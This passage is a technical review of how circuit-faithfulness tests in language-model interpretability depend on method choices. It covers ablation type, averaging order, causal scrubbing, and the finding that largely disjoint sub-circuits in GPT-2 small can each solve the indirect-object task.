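The 87% also depends on the test method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. They then rescored the published IOI sub-circuit, changing the method step by step.

| Change to the test | Effect on the share of the logit difference recovered |
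|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher, with a median well over 100% at the specified token positions |
| Use counterfactual values instead of averages | Lower, though the difference was not statistically significant for edges |
| Ignore which token positions the sub-circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Take a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

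The first result is awkward because testing specific edges at specific positions comes closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed. A score above 100% means the sub-circuit's output favors the right name more strongly than the full model's does. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports a sub-circuit in Gemma-2-2B that outperformed the full model, and attributes this to the sub-circuit leaving out heads that suppress the right answer.

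The order of averaging and dividing matters because a prompt's percentage can become very large when the full model's logit difference is near zero. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the sub-circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 98%, while averaging the two percentages, 75% and 1,000%, gives 538%. On real IOI prompts, Miller and colleagues found individual scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The scores varied widely even without these outliers, so a sub-circuit that matches the model on average may match it poorly on many single prompts.

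Scores also depend on the order of the names. Miller and colleagues got higher scores when the right answer was the second name in the sentence than when it was the first. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for sub-circuits that keep 5% of GPT-2's edges. A sub-circuit found on prompts where the answer was the first name had a faithfulness of −0.12 on those prompts and 0.20 on prompts where it was the second.

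Averaging before comparing can remove effects that the test isn't meant to explain. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* gives the example of asking which of two animals is bigger. A model may favour one animal's name simply because the word is common. If the test set also includes questions about which is smaller, this preference cancels out on average, and the test can leave out the components behind it. But real errors can cancel in the same way. The paper also warns that the fraction of loss recovered can be misleading. If a model is usually right and confident, the counterfactual input causes a very large loss, and even a poor hypothesis recovers nearly all of it. Comparing against the loss from a uniform guess would be stricter.

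The choice of ablation determines which sub-circuit counts as correct. In the earlier tests on compiled transformers, ACDC recovered the true sub-circuits perfectly with zeros but did badly with counterfactual values. Miller and colleagues explain why with a compiled model that computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge in its reference sub-circuit carries only each token's position, which is the same on every prompt. The edge is therefore necessary under zero ablation, which removes the position information, but not under counterfactual ablation, which replaces it with an identical value from another prompt. Once Miller and colleagues matched the reference sub-circuit to the ablation, ACDC and two other search methods recovered it perfectly.

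*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares testing nodes with testing edges in five Pythia models. The node test is more lenient, because it lets a component send clean values along all its outgoing edges if the sub-circuit contains at least one of them. The edge test allows clean values only along the selected edges. For the same set of edges, accuracy was higher under the node test than under the edge test, by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. Most of the node test's apparent success came from edges that the search had not selected.

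### Causal scrubbing and statistical tests

All these tests check where a computation happens. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, also checks a claim about what each part computes:

1. State what information each component is supposed to pass on.
2. Copy the network into a tree, as in path patching, so that each path has its own input.
3. On each path, replace the input with a random one that should give the same information according to the explanation.
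4. Measure how much of the behaviour survives.

If the duplicate token heads pass on only the position of the first "John", we should be able to replace their output with the output from a sentence about other people whose repeated name is in the same place, without changing the result. Wang and colleagues made a swap of this kind, and it hardly affected the logit difference. Causal scrubbing is a much stricter test because it makes every swap that the explanation permits at the same time. For example, in the path-patching tests described earlier, the three claims in the standard account of induction heads scored between 49% and 64% separately but only 28% together.

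Because a deep network has so many paths, Miller and colleagues consider such tests often intractable and left them out of their own experiments.

Statistical tests check more modest claims, such as whether a sub-circuit does better than chance. Li and Subramani credit Shi and colleagues (2024) with formal tests for necessity, sufficiency and minimality. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, many published sub-circuits fail strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

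The result depends on what the sub-circuit is compared with. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of its 75 sub-circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and all 75 beat every random set. This shows that not just any set of that size would do, but random edges seldom form a connected route, so they are easy to beat. Li and Subramani used a stricter test of whether a sub-circuit is necessary. They compared the accuracy lost by ablating a task's sub-circuit with the accuracy lost by ablating randomly chosen components outside it, matched in number and type. For evaluating logical expressions, ablating the sub-circuit reduced accuracy little more than ablating the random components, even though largely the same components had appeared in the sub-circuit across prompts.

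### Two sub-circuits that share 96 edges

Even a sub-circuit that passes these tests may not be the only one. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for alternatives in GPT-2 small. They first learned a mask over the edges, much as edge pruning does. The training rewarded accuracy, penalised size, and pushed the rest of the network towards chance performance when it ran without the selected edges. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges from the first sub-circuit $R$:

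$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

Here $E$ is the set of all edges, $l_e$ is the learned score of edge $e$, and $\sigma$ maps that score to a value between 0 and 1.

For IOI, the two searches found sub-circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. With all other edges set to zero, each sub-circuit gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every test prompt. The two shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in at least one of them. Without the penalty, two runs with different random seeds shared 18.5%. On eight other sets of prompts, mostly about grammar, the two sub-circuits in each pair shared 5% to 11% of their edges, and each got at least 91% of prompts right.

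The two sub-circuits share 96 edges, about twice the 46 or so that two random sets of these sizes would share, though Chen, Jin and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance. Each sub-circuit contains few of the network's edges but uses about 70% of its components. Their components overlapped by 64%, not much more than the 54% expected from random choices of that many components.

Across 20 searches with the penalty, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one sub-circuit, but only 11 appeared in every one. Yet when the researchers ran a shared core of 11 edges on its own, it got more than 90% of prompts right. They then reduced the core to three edges, which had an accuracy of 86.7%. In this smaller circuit, the signal runs from the embedding to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the logits.

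Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of whatever name it attends to, so it seems a strange choice for a circuit that has to produce the right name. The explanation is probably that its query and key inputs are set to zero, which should make it attend equally to every position. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head suppresses "John" about twice as much. That solves the task, but in the full model the same head mostly attends to "Mary" and lowers the logit of the right answer. If this explanation is correct, the three edges are sufficient for a reason that has little to do with how GPT-2 small normally completes the sentence.

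Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. The large drop is hard to understand because cutting head 10.7's value input should matter less once the head has lost its edge to the logits.

Chen, Jin and colleagues could not find a good IOI sub-circuit when they banned all three edges, but they could when they split the prompts by name order and searched on each half. They conclude that no edge is indispensable. But splitting the prompts makes the task much easier, because the answer is always the first name in the sentence in one half and always the second in the other. A sub-circuit can therefore succeed without detecting which name occurs twice.

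### Whether an explanation can be unique at all

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* summarises a study in which Méloux and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network has only one valid explanation. They trained networks on logical functions, using networks small enough to list every explanation that met the usual criteria. Several different sub-circuits reproduced a network without error, a single sub-circuit had several valid interpretations, and a single network matched several different algorithms. The number of valid explanations rose steeply with network size.

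For transformers, Chen, Jin and colleagues offer a counting argument. They assume that the effects of the selected edges on the output simply add up. If there are $E$ edges and a sub-circuit keeps $s$ of them, there are $\binom{E}{s}$ possible sub-circuits. Let $D$ be the number of output values to match across all prompts, and $B$ the largest effect that one edge can have on any of them. Rounding each output to the nearest multiple of $\delta$ leaves at most

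$$\left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

distinguishable results. If there are more sub-circuits than results, at least two sub-circuits must give nearly the same output. A further count shows when some such pair must also have little overlap.

The argument proves less than the paper suggests. It shows that two sub-circuits can agree with each other, but their agreement with the full model is a separate assumption. The proof also treats each component's output as a single edge, which gives GPT-2 small $12 \times 13 = 156$ edges and at most $2^{156}$ sub-circuits. Since the bound on the number of results is at least $2^D$, the argument can't guarantee a match once $D$ reaches 156, even with one output value per prompt. The experiments on interactions also showed that effects don't simply add up in a real transformer. The experimental evidence for many sub-circuits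 is therefore much stronger than the theorem.

### Different edges, same function

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether sub-circuits that look different also behave differently. In its copying task, the model receives a random sequence of five words, a target word, ten distracting words, and the first five words again, and should then repeat the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data and added a fifth, mixed condition. They ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 sub-circuits.

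Sub-circuits from different bands contained different edges, with any two sharing 37% on average in the largest model. But two sub-circuits from the same band shared only 39%, so most of the variation came from repeating the search with fresh examples.

To test whether the remaining differences mattered, the researchers took the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges found for only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on every band. Transfer efficiency is

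$$\frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the band where the edges were found}}$$

A value near 1 means the extra edges help everywhere, and a value near 0 means they are specialised. The value was 0.97 in the largest model, where the gains were 73.3 and 75.6 percentage points, and lowest in the smallest model, at 0.81. The supposedly specialised edges alone produced no correct answers, and about nine in ten of them appeared in only one of the three searches.

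This result would mean little if the test couldn't detect real specialisation, so the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or look up a memorised answer, depending on the first token. They kept six models in which separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and lookup on MLP blocks. Transfer efficiency between the two rules averaged −0.06, so the test can detect at least this very clear separation.

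The main analysis was repeated on subject–verb agreement. For each model, a sub-circuit's accuracy on its own band was compared with its accuracy on other bands, and the difference was checked against all 216 ways of relabelling the sub-circuits within each repeat. Only one of the five models showed a statistically significant advantage for a sub-circuit's own band, of 1.9 percentage points.

Another experiment swapped the residual stream at the final position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output then followed the other prompt at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism because the swaps worked best late in the network (for example, after layer 21 or 23 of 24). By that point the stream may already contain the answer, and two different mechanisms could write the same answer in the same form.

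### Consistent components that serve every task

Li and Subramani find that component-level sub-circuits are stable but hardly specific to a task, while neuron-level ones are task-specific but unstable. Ablating a task's own neuron-level sub-circuit lowered accuracy on that task by 27 to 29 percentage points more than ablating another task's did. The gap was far smaller for component-level sub-circuits.

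One test split pairs of component-level sub-circuits into the part they shared and the part unique to each task. Ablating the shared part caused the largest loss on every task except addition. Ablating a unique part usually hurt the other tasks about as much as its own. The part unique to addition did mainly affect its own task, since ablating it removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the sub-circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the beginning-of-text token on every task.

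A component-level sub-circuit may depend more on the method that found it than on the task it is supposed to explain. For the same task, the component-level sub-circuits found with integrated gradients and with relevance patching overlapped by only 23%. The sub-circuits for two different tasks, both found with integrated gradients, overlapped by 56%.

### How far parallel paths explain the disagreement

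Distinguishing edges from components resolves some of the disagreement. Skip connections create many paths between the same two components. For example, GPT-2 small has $2 \times 26^2 = 1{,}352$ paths from a head in layer 5 to one in layer 8. A search that removes the direct edge may be able to keep another route, so two sub-circuits can use mostly the same components but share few edges. The stable components Li and Subramani found are therefore compatible with the unstable edges in the other two studies.

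Parallel paths also help explain why repeated searches differ. When several edges can do the same job, small differences between prompts decide which one a search drops. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that edges unique to one band tend to lie near the cut-off for selection. The few edges common to 20 sub-circuits are a poor measure of what those sub-circuits share, because an edge that most searches select drops out of the intersection if a single search finds a substitute. In the copying task, edges present in all five conditions recovered between 14% and 71% of a sub-circuit's accuracy, depending on the model, while edges present in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of it in every model but the smallest.

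It is much less clear that GPT-2 small contains two complete IOI mechanisms running side by side. If it did, removing one should leave the other working. Removing the first sub-circuit of Chen, Jin and colleagues leaves 1,193 of the second one's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about the same as guessing between the names. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both, or setting more than a thousand edges to zero disrupts the rest of the model. The searches also rewarded sub-circuits whose removal caused this kind of drop in accuracy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* similarly notes that its results are evidence of unstable searches and interchangeable sub-circuits, but that only ablating several sub-circuits together could show that the model has independent mechanisms.

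The sub-circuits probably vary partly because the test is loose. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran edge pruning on IOI with two different training losses. When the sub-circuit had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the least similar pair of runs shared 34% of their edges. When it only had to solve the task, this fell to 6%. They take the higher figure as a sign that matching the full output makes the results appear stable. The difference could equally mean that choosing between two names is too easy a requirement to identify a mechanism.

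Li and Subramani's two methods scored the same components on the same prompts, but their scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Parallel paths can't explain this gap so easily. Circuits with the same components can also perform different computations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work in which the same IOI head kept its general role but carried different internal signals for different sentence templates. Comparing nodes or edges would not detect this difference.
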